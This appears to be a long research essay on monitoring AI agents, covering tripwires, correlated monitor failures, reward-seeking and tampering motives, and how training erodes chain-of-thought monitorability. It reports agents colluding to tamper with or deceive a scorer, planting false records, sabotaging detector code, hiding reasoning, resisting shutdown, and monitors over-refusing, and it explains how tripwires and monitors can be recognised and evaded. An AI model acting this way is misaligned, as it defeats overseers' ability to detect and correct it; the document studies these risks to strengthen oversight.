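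### Tripwires

Unlike planted violations, which test the monitor, tripwires are checks on the agent that exist only to reveal interference. For example, the company could add a file that appears to contain the monitor's settings but that the monitor never reads. The billing agent doesn't need to open this file to repair the software, so a change to it is a strong sign that the agent has tried to interfere, and nobody has to decide whether the agent's explanation for the change is plausible.

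Suppose the company sets 20 tripwires and an agent that is looking for ways past its monitor touches each one with probability 0.2. If the agent doesn't recognise them and each touch is independent of the others, it avoids all 20 with probability

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012,

or about 1.2% of the time. Each tripwire is weak, but together they would nearly always catch the agent.

This protection weakens quickly if the agent learns to recognize tripwires. An agent that can recognize 15 of the 20 will avoid the other five 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. One shared clue, such as the same creation date on every file, could reveal all the tripwires. If the agent has a 30% chance of noticing such a clue, it escapes detection about 31% of the time, however many tripwires the company adds.

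Honest agents may also touch a tripwire by accident. An agent that tends to delete test files, as Gemini CLI does, might delete a fake settings file while tidying up. If each tripwire has a 0.1% chance of being touched in an ordinary run, 20 of them will raise a false alarm in about 2% of runs. Investigators therefore need to read the rest of the run before concluding that the agent was trying to defeat its monitor.

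### Why not to punish an agent caught by a tripwire

A developer who catches an agent this way may want to train it not to interfere again. Byrnes argues against this in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He compares the agent to a prisoner whom the guards catch and punish after several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the front door open and a bus is waiting outside, the prisoner will still leave, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail but didn't make him want to be free any less.

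On this account, the agent favours breaking rules when it can get away with it and avoids breaking them when it would be caught. A penalty for touching a tripwire teaches the agent that this particular opportunity was one where it would be caught. The agent therefore gets better at recognising traps but remains just as likely to exploit real opportunities.

Byrnes argues by analogy, mainly about future systems that learn much as human brains do. He thinks the argument would also apply to language models if most of their ability came from reinforcement learning. In the experiments by Baker et al. and Uesato et al. described earlier, penalised agents learned to evade their monitors, which is consistent with his argument. But in some of the coding experiments with probes, the penalties prevented cheating, so punishment doesn't always teach evasion.

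Tripwires can also deter an agent that nobody has trained on them. Suppose it gains 10 points if it disables the monitor successfully and loses 8 if it falls into a trap. If it can't tell the two apart, and a fraction *t* of the apparent opportunities are traps, it expects to gain

10(1 − *t*) − 8*t* = 10 − 18*t*

from each attempt. It should therefore leave them all alone once more than about 56% are traps. Byrnes treats this use as a separate question from whether the agent wants to break rules. He expects very powerful AIs to be able to tell real opportunities from traps, and the deterrent would then fail.

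He still thinks developers should use traps, but only to check whether their other methods have worked. If the billing agent changed the fake settings file, the company would pause the agent and find out why, without reducing its reward. The company might discover that a badly designed task had rewarded the agent for getting past the monitor, and fix the task.

Even this use can select for models that evade the tripwires if developers keep replacing models until one passes. Suppose every model they produce would interfere with its monitor, and each has a 1.2% chance of triggering none of the 20 tripwires. After 50 models, there is about a 44% chance that at least one has passed. The developers can test that model again with tripwires that were not used to select it. If the model passed by luck, the new set will catch it nearly 99% of the time, but if it passed because it recognises traps,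 it may recognise the new ones too.

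## Do several different monitors fail independently?

An agent that recognises one set of tripwires may recognise the next, and an agent that evades one monitor may likewise evade another. A company that runs two monitors side by side expects one to catch what the other misses. Developers who train on one monitor's verdict and hold another back as a check rely on the same expectation. If different monitors mostly miss different things, the looser rule that Kokotajlo accepts is fairly safe. If they tend to miss the same things, an agent that learns to evade one has probably learned to evade the check, and Mowshowitz's stricter rule looks much better.

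### How much a second monitor adds

Suppose the billing agent's company runs a chain-of-thought monitor and a probe, and each misses 10% of the agent's forbidden edits (the numbers are invented). If the misses are independent, both monitors miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the edits. More generally, if each monitor misses a fraction *p* and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the fraction that both miss is

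*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

The correlation ρ between two monitors' misses is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the monitors miss exactly the same edits. If each monitor misses 10% of edits and ρ = 0.5, they both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5% of edits.

Dividing the formula by *p* gives *p* + ρ(1 − *p*), the chance that the probe misses an edit that the chain-of-thought monitor has missed. This chance is 10% if the misses are independent and 55% at ρ = 0.5. It is the relevant number for a held-out monitor, which is meant to catch what the other monitor missed.

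Acting whenever either monitor flags a run also produces more false alarms. If each monitor independently raises a false alarm on 1% of honest runs, at least one does so on 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of them. At ρ = 0.5 the false alarms overlap more, and the total is about 1.5%. With independent monitors, acting only when both flag a run reduces false alarms to 0.01% but lets 19% of forbidden edits through. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) therefore recommends acting on either flag when the monitors miss different things, and requiring both when they raise different false alarms.

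### Why the average misleads once training starts

These figures describe the edits an agent makes before anyone trains it against its monitors. Suppose the misses are independent, and developers withhold the reward whenever either monitor flags a run. Cheating is still rewarded in the 1% of cases that both monitors miss, so training makes those cases more common. If the agent keeps cheating, nearly all its forbidden edits may eventually escape both monitors. The 1% measured before training indicates how rarely the agent will stumble on such an edit, but not how often it will make one after being rewarded for it.

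If the developers penalise only the chain-of-thought monitor's flags, training favours the edits that this monitor misses. If it favours them all equally, the probe will miss 10% of them if the two monitors' misses are independent and 55% at ρ = 0.5. But training may favour some of them more than others, such as edits with a misleading comment, which is easy to repeat. If that comment also causes the probe to miss the edit, the edits that remain after training will be the ones both monitors miss.

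### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers proposed a similar form of redundancy, called N-version programming, in the 1970s. Several programmers separately write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. This would be very reliable if the versions failed independently. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

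Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After passing 200 random tests, every program ran on the same million further tests, and the researchers compared its results with a trusted reference program's.

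The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed. One Virginia program failed on 71 tests, and two Irvine programs failed on all of them.

Some of the shared failures came from programmers making the same mistake. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places.

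Redundancy still helped: on average, a majority vote among three versions failed on 0.004% of tests, about a seventeenth of the rate for a single program. But given the individual failure rates, a vote among three programs that failed independently would have been wrong only about once in a million tests, several hundred times less often than a single program.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, whose group had developed the method, and three former students argued that the experiment's student programmers had programmed too casually and tested too little. They added that UCLA's own experiment had found few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they could find no sign that the UCLA study had tested independence. They also said that a NASA project with 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, had confirmed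 their result. Years later, Cai, Lyu (one of the critics) and Vouk still called the correlation of faults debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Knight and Leveson had themselves warned that their result might not extend to other programs.

According to the reply, many of the programs that failed together had unrelated faults, sometimes in different parts of the code, that happened to affect the same inputs. Two monitors with different designs could likewise fail on the same run because that run is hard to judge. For example, a coding agent might loosen a test that was in fact too strict, and both a probe and a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might misjudge the change.

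### Language models repeat each other's mistakes

Many monitors are language models trained on overlapping data, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger comparison and 60% in the smaller, compared with the 13% and 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

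*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Its similarity score corrects for agreement by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. If they actually match on 91%, the score is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. For two equally accurate monitors giving yes-or-no verdicts, this score is the same as ρ. The full measure also uses the probabilities models give to each answer.

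In one experiment, nine models judged the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. Using a different model as the judge therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. A common formula for the number of independent judges that *k* correlated ones are worth is

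*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ].

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of nine judges was 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas with independent errors this would be expected on fewer than one item in the whole set. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

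These studies cover wrong answers and poor judgements, and none of the models was trying to deceive the judge. They are evidence that two language-model monitors will start out with correlated errors, but they can't show what happens after an agent has trained against one of the monitors.

### Readers of text and readers of activations

Monitors that read the same text also all miss whatever the text leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave reasoning models misleading hints and checked whether their reasoning and answers acknowledged the hints. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it.

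Adding more monitors that read the text for an admission cannot bring the miss rate below that 11.8%. If two such monitors each independently miss 10% of the remaining cases, then each misses about 21% of all cases and both miss about 13%, a correlation of about 0.5. All of that correlation comes from the cases that left no trace in the text.

A probe can catch some of these cases. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared two versions of a model that denied having the same hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. With the reasoning removed, nothing in the transcripts distinguished the two, but a probe scored the lie higher than the honest denial 99.5% of the time.

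They also compared probes with text monitors on agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest steps, the best probe on the Qwen3.5-397B agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a Kimi K3 monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. At least a quarter of the sabotage steps were therefore caught by the probe but missed by the text monitor. The difference doesn't show how often the text monitor caught steps that the probe missed.

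Some of a probe's apparent advantage may also come from evidence that a text monitor could use, in which case the probe partly repeats the text monitor's check. *A False Average* (2026) fitted a probe to the activations of a small model as it read records of coding runs in which someone had rewritten the reasoning to hide the cheating. The probe's AUC was 0.94. When the small model saw only the actions, the AUC was still 0.71 to 0.78, and an ordinary monitor reading those actions scored 0.73.

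### Whether probes differ more from each other

Developers can replace a failed probe with a different one, but a new chain-of-thought monitor can't find a plan that the agent has stopped writing down. Supporters of training on probes therefore expect different probes to share fewer misses than different chain-of-thought monitors do.

But probes can share a blind spot too. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. Their probe caught 94% of these denials. The model behaved normally with free users but also denied having the goal when talking to them, and the probe flagged only 2% of those denials. Perhaps the model did not represent the goal as its own with free users. If so, any probe that looks for conscious lying would have missed those denials, whatever layer it read. The general deception probes that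 Taufeeque and colleagues refitted after training had a similar problem.

*Held-out Monitors Sometimes Degrade, Even When Not Trained Against* (Joey Yudelson, Aether Research, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a direct comparison. Yudelson trained a small model on coding tasks where cheating was easy, and penalised it using one of six monitors while holding out the other five. In four of the monitors, either a weak or a strong language model read the output alone or the output and the reasoning. The other two were probes.

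When the model learned to fool the weak monitor that read only the output, it usually also fooled the one that read the reasoning, and vice versa. Yudelson thinks language-model monitors probably get worse together more than probes and language-model monitors do. But training against a probe also seemed to make all the language-model monitors worse, and the margins of error were wide. In one run, the model learned to declare hundreds of times that its code was excellent. This completely fooled the weak monitors and made the strong ones rate honest code as suspicious too. The AUC of the better strong monitor fell from 0.996 to 0.810, and both probes ended up no better than guessing.

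Yudelson ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so they could respond only to the text, and a trick in the text could affect all six monitors. Probes on the trained model's own activations might have held up better, or they might have drifted. The experiment also covered only one model and one kind of task, and some comparisons had few runs.

### Choosing monitors that differ

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that extra layers of protection add nothing if their failures are perfectly correlated. A less accurate monitor can therefore be the better one to add. Suppose the company already has a monitor that misses 10% of forbidden edits. Adding a second that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, leaves 5.5% of forbidden edits undetected. Adding one that misses 30% but fails independently leaves 3%.

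Giving the monitors different inputs probably does the most to make their failures less correlated, because no design can recover information that a monitor never receives. For the billing agent, the company could combine a monitor that reads the chain of thought, a probe, and a program that reruns the original tests. The test program doesn't depend on what the agent writes or how it represents its plan.

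Monitors with the same input can still learn from different examples. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained only on neutrally worded examples learned shortcuts that failed after trivial changes. Adding four writing styles to the training examples produced probes that worked on new styles. Two probes trained on the same narrow examples would probably share the same shortcuts.

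Monitors with different base models or owners are less independent than one might expect. In the larger comparison by Kim and colleagues, pairs of models agreed on an average of 42% of the questions they both got wrong. Sharing a company raised that rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although nobody has announced a connection between them.

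Ownership matters more when a group of developers shares a reason to leave something out. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions, so another model with the same training would not flag those answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a Claude model to label them. However, when the same researchers tried monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI on the sabotage runs, the companies' systems blocked so many requests that those monitors did worse than the best open ones.

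### The measurement that would settle it

To answer the question, researchers would have to count the violations that both monitors miss, before and after training an agent with a penalty for one monitor's flags. They would set both monitors to the same false-alarm rate and identify violations without using either one, for example by running hidden tests. The second count would use the violations that the trained agent commits. They would also need an agent trained without any penalty for comparison, because monitors can get worse during ordinary training.

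Suppose training raises the chain-of-thought monitor's miss rate from 10% to 80%, and a held-out probe catches 90% of the violations that monitor misses, both before and after training. The share of violations that both miss then rises from 1% to 8%. If the probe instead catches only 30% of the violations the chain-of-thought monitor misses after training, that share rises to 56%. Before training, the two monitors would have looked equally independent in either case.

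Yudelson did not measure joint misses, but suggests that future experiments report how often a held-out monitor misses a cheating model at the end of training. That rate may depend on the threshold. In Yudelson's runs, the held-out monitors tended to score cheats as less suspicious, even when they still ranked them above honest work. Researchers should therefore count misses both at the old threshold and at a new one set using the trained agent's honest runs.

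They would also need many violations. With 1,000 violations and a joint miss rate of 1%, they would see ten joint misses on average, but chance alone could make that four or 17. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. A company could realistically learn whether its probe still catches most of what its text monitor misses, but not whether the two will almost never fail together.

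## Do trained agents acquire a motive to interfere with what evaluates them?

A company can measure whether its monitors miss the same violations, but an agent looking for a gap may find one the measurement didn't cover. Researchers disagree about whether training on reward produces agents that look for such gaps. Some expect a capable agent to pursue reward itself and to take control of whatever supplies it. Others think training builds habits and interests that need not include reward.

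### Why a reward-seeker would take over its reward

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare a reward-seeking AI to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. The arrangement works while the cub is weak, but an adult grizzly that understands its own strength can take the fish, so it has no reason to do the tricks.

An AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory. In reinforcement learning theory, the reward mechanism is outside the agent's environment, where no action can reach it, but a real agent may be able to reach the computer that stores the number. If the agent understands how its training works, it may notice that every past success ended with a high value in the same memory location. Writing a high value there would then look like a way to succeed at every future task. Bengio and colleagues conclude that, under mild assumptions,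 the policy with the highest long-term reward is one that tampers with its reward. Africa and Ting found a similar result for agents that grade themselves.

Good behaviour during training doesn't rule out such a motive. In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. The agent can explain its rewards by the state of the world or by what the camera sees, and both explanations fit all its experience as long as the camera points at the box. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) points out that the agent may decide that people were pleased by the sending of the reward, and "no observation can refute that".

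The agent could test the camera explanation by interfering once and watching what happens to its reward. For this to end in tampering, the agent must be good at working out where its reward comes from, and it must take the camera explanation seriously. The test must have little downside for the agent, and the agent must value what it would learn. It must also be able to interfere and to overcome the people who would try to stop it.

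Suppose, using invented numbers, that the billing agent earns an average of 0.6 points per task by honest work and thinks there is a 1% chance that its reward depends only on the recorded score. If the reward does depend only on that score, tampering would earn 1 point per task, a gain of 0.4. Testing this would take one task, so the agent would lose at most 0.6 points. With 1,000 tasks ahead, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4 points, so the test is worthwhile. With 100 tasks ahead, the expected gain is only 0.4 points, and the agent does better to keep working honestly. An agent that looks far ahead therefore has a reason to investigate even an unlikely opportunity, which is why Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia as a possible remedy.

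Bengio and colleagues expect that an agent trying to maximise its reward would hide its intentions until it could stop people from switching it off. A monitor that might reveal those intentions would be an obstacle from the start. But critics question whether training produces agents that try to maximise their reward.

### Why training on reward may not produce a reward-seeker

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes the best-known case against this assumption. It discusses policy-gradient methods, which use reward only to make some actions more likely than others. This process doesn't require the network to represent the reward, let alone pursue it.

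Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment, the robot's network is probably processing rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns that the button causes these updates, it still has no habit of acting to get the button pressed, and pressing the button itself would only train it to do so more.

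Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that such agents need not make reward their main aim. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their main aim. Selection also can't separate things that always occur together. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects equally.

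An agent that cares about something other than reward may even avoid tampering. A robot that wants tidy rooms can predict that pressing its own reward button would turn it into a robot that presses the button instead of tidying. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

Reward stops matching success at the task when graders make mistakes, as they nearly always do. Suppose 5% of faulty repairs pass the billing tests. An agent that aims to produce working software will discard a repair when it notices a fault, whereas an agent that aims to pass the tests will submit it and sometimes get the reward. Training then favours the second agent, if only slightly. Unfamiliar tasks add to this pressure. To play a new video game well, an agent must first work out what scores points, so training on many such games rewards skill at working out how scoring works. Neither pressure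 proves that the agent will want reward in general, but both make an interest in the grader more useful than Turner's robot example suggests.

Turner has since withdrawn part of his argument. In 2022, he argued that an agent early in training probably wouldn't think about reward, so training would have no such thoughts to reinforce. But a language model has already been trained on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. In a later essay, Turner considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, partly because a model may absorb the stereotype that clever AIs seek reward and apply it to itself. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward-seeker spontaneously.

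An agent can also have a motive to interfere without caring about reward. Turner's essay includes a remark by Quintin Pope, who developed the idea with him, that the AI would probably want to control the button to prevent changes to its values. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) takes the general argument that interruption threatens almost any goal and applies it to an agent that aims to protect human welfare. If the agent treats that goal as settled and sees nothing useful in being corrected, it has a reason to keep people from using their veto, since it can do that without harming anyone. Clark doesn't predict that the agent will act on this incentive, because it may have no practical way to do so. Turner's argument is therefore a reason to doubt only the reward motive, and the billing company would still need evidence about the others.

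### Two experiments at Anthropic

In a later essay, Turner makes a distinction similar to the earlier one between exploiting tests and tampering with them. He calls exploiting tests "specification gaming". His other category, "reward optimization", covers any pursuit of the reward signal for its own sake, with or without tampering. He regards nearly everything developers have observed as specification gaming.

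Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested whether a model that learns to cheat on tasks will also tamper with its own reward. The researchers trained a Claude model on a series of tasks it could cheat on, first by flattery and later by falsifying a checklist. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code for its own reward, which it had never been able to do in training. The model edited that code in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

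Turner counts this result as support, because the model almost never tampered even though the researchers had pushed it to. Bengio and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that leading models are capable of weak forms of tampering in engineered scenarios. Both readings can be right, because a model may be able to tamper without being inclined to. But the model had received far less reinforcement learning on long tasks than current agents, so its low rate is weak evidence that current agents would rarely tamper.

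For a later Anthropic paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on some of the company's real coding environments where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that had earned it no reward, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of attempts.

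This result is closer to the billing company's worry than the 2024 one, because the model weakened a tool for catching its own kind of cheating. It is also hard to explain as a narrow habit, since sabotaging a detector requires different actions from cheating on a test. However, the researchers had taught the model about the cheats and chosen environments where the cheats worked, so the 12% doesn't estimate how often ordinary models do this.

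MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that when the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. If cheating had simply taught the model to pursue reward, changing the instructions should have made little difference, because the rewarded actions were the same. The result fits better with a model that learned what kind of agent it was from its own actions. It therefore supports Turner's doubts about reward as a goal, while showing that training can produce a motive to interfere without making reward a goal.

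### Agents that studied their scorer

By 2026, agents were cheating often enough to disrupt measurements of their ability. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or found the expected answer in code it was not supposed to see.

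METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
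| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The report shows that a model trained by current methods will exploit an evaluation's weaknesses, but most of its examples are specification gaming. METR also warns that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which would be surprising if cheating came only from a fixed goal. Some incidents OpenAI shared with METR are more worrying, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

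In July, some of OpenAI's agents went much further and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation adds that the reason they gave most often was to trick or tamper with the scorer.

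The trouble usually began with agents whose tasks were unintentionally impossible. To pass, an agent had to submit a piece of data as proof that it had broken into a target program. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce this proof without doing the task. But they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject a proof obtained by cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to make the proof look legitimate. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have passed without this extra work.

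Some agents tried to interfere with the scorer itself, and others tried to game it by falsifying the record it would read. Agents planted false command results in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases the investigators found were small trials. They didn't see any agent succeed in rewriting the original records afterwards. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, so most of this effort targeted software.

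This is strong evidence of planning pressure, but it doesn't establish that the agents wanted reward for its own sake. Turner counts an agent as a reward-seeker if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. An agent with an impossible task never faces that choice, because it can't complete the task. Some agents also deliberately ended their own runs, at the risk of failing, to gather information about the scorer for the other agents. An agent that wanted only a high score for itself would have no obvious reason to do that.

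The investigation also can't show how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and Wijk and colleagues studied only those that used the message board. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. At least one agent that learned of the attack refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, so the circumstances didn't lead every agent to join.

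### A shortcut, a choice or a lasting goal

When an agent interferes with its scorer, it may be repeating a shortcut that earned reward in training. It may be choosing to interfere because of its circumstances, such as an impossible task or encouragement from other agents. Or it may have a lasting goal, such as getting a high score, that it would pursue in many settings. The agent's own words aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. As Turner points out, a model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what it has read about AIs, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake.

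The distinction affects what the billing company should do. If the agent has learned a shortcut, the company can restore the original tests before scoring and train away the habit. If the agent interferes only when it can't succeed honestly, the company can screen out impossible tasks and give credit for correctly reporting that a bug can't be fixed. An agent with a lasting goal would look for another way to achieve it after either fix.

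Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by changing the agent's situation and observing which behaviour persists. For each explanation, the table gives the result to expect if it alone accounted for the behaviour.

| Situation | Learned shortcut | Choice in context | Lasting goal of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An easy task with a familiar loophole | Uses the loophole | Does the task | Uses whichever scores better |
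| An impossible task with an unfamiliar scorer | Tries the old trick or fails | May look for a way to interfere | Looks for a way to interfere |
| A solvable task with an unfamiliar scorer that will record a pass only if the agent tampers | Does the task | Does the task | Tampers |

The last situation is the most informative, because it separates the score from a task the agent can do. The agent would need to know that honest work will go unrecorded, and its instructions must not tell it to maximise its score. By a similar standard, Turner would accept that ordinary training had produced a reward-seeker if the agent chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and tried to influence the reward signal itself. To check whether the model was merely acting out a stereotype, he suggests repeating the test on a model trained without any text about AI.

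The researchers would also need to know what training contributed. They could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with working loopholes and one with the loopholes repaired, and test both in all three situations. If both copies interfered equally often and only on impossible tasks, the circumstances would be the likely cause. If the copy trained with loopholes also tampered on solvable tasks with new scorers, it would have learned something much broader than a shortcut from its training. To see whether the motive lasts, they could then train that copy further on repaired tasks and test it again.

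Nobody has published this experiment on a model like those in the July incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. This is especially relevant because, as Greenblatt notes, OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If some of those runs earned reward, the July behaviour may have been partly learned.

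On present evidence, the July agents seem most likely to have chosen their actions in response to their situation. Their tasks were impossible, other agents were urging them on, and they invented new methods rather than repeating one they had already learned. Training probably made that choice more likely by rewarding persistence and passing scores, and Anthropic's 2025 result shows that a model that learns to cheat can go on to sabotage a detector. A lasting desire for reward remains unproven. But a monitor can fail even if agents have no such desire, since the July agents worked for days against a check they only imagined.

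The proposed experiment could also miss the most dangerous agent. An agent with a lasting goal might recognise the test and do the task honestly until it had a better opportunity, as Bengio and colleagues predict. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and was somewhat reassured that the model's misconduct was so open. It would worry more if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR says a conventional test before release can't rule out that possibility, and that checking would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

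## Does optimization reach a monitor that is never trained against?

An agent's monitor can stop working even if the agent has no motive to interfere with it. Suppose the billing company never lets a flag affect the reward. The agent still trains for thousands of steps on passing tests, which may make its reasoning less informative. If so, the monitor gets worse, and the company can't prevent this by removing a penalty, because there is none. The experiments with probes showed that activations can drift during ordinary training. For chains of thought, some researchers have found a large loss of informativeness and others almost none.

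### Penalties on the answer that reach the reasoning

*Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* (2025) describes a direct test in which researchers trained Qwen3-4B on small puzzles and penalised only what it wrote after its reasoning. In one puzzle, the model had to work out which objects would set off a detector. When the researchers penalised the word "detector" in the answer, the word also disappeared from the chain of thought in some runs.

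In another puzzle, the model had to submit a number to a checking program. The researchers had changed the expected number so that the model could pass only by cheating, either by reading the stored answer or by altering the program. A language-model judge penalised the model for talking about reading the program's code. The judge saw only the model's short explanation of each command, not the command or the reasoning. Mentions of reading the code became less frequent in both the explanations and the reasoning. In most attempts, the model read the code while claiming in the same turn that it couldn't.

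Shared weights can cause this spillover, as Korbak and colleagues had warned. It can also happen because the answer depends on the reasoning before it. Suppose the billing agent's summary for the customer mentions a test edit 80% of the time when its reasoning mentions the edit, and 20% of the time when its reasoning doesn't (the numbers are invented). If each mention in the summary loses 1 point, the agent loses 0.8 points on average when its reasoning mentions the edit and 0.2 when it doesn't. Training then favours leaving the edit out of the reasoning by 0.6 points, although no grader has read the reasoning.

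The researchers also tried having one model write the reasoning and another write the answer, a simplified version of a proposal by Kokotajlo. This sometimes kept the word "detector" in the chain of thought, but the results varied a lot. Separate weights would not remove the second cause if both models learn from the same reward.

These puzzles were small, and leaving out a word is different from leaving out a plan. The judge's penalty also reduced the share of puzzles the model passed by 11 percentage points, although a longer run recovered some of that loss. Still, the result is a concern for a company that trains its agent to write reassuring summaries, because the training may also make the agent's reasoning more reassuring.

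### Shorter reasoning and favoured models

Developers often reward brevity because long reasoning costs money. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B for reaching correct answers with less text. A language-model judge then rated how completely and clearly the model's reasoning explained each answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. After 200 training steps, the average rating had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of hard science questions, but only from 3.96 to 3.87 on a broader set of exam questions. Because the ratings cover ordinary reasoning, they don't measure how much more cheating a monitor would miss.

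Developers can also apply optimization pressure by choosing between models. Suppose one candidate for the billing job cheats in 4% of runs and its monitor catches 90% of the cheating, so the company sees flags in 3.6% of runs. Another candidate cheats in 6% of runs, but its monitor catches only 40% of the cheating, so the company sees flags in 2.4%. If the company picks the candidate with fewer flags, it gets the one that cheats more and is caught less often. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Such an evaluation is sensible, but it can favour models that hide their misconduct if it relies on the same evidence as the monitor.

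### Three tasks with a loophole

The strongest evidence that task reward alone can defeat a monitor comes from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on three tasks:

- On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the model could see two of the three tests. Its reward depended only on those two, so it could write in their answers.
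- On BigMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the checking program accepted the correct answer or any negative number.
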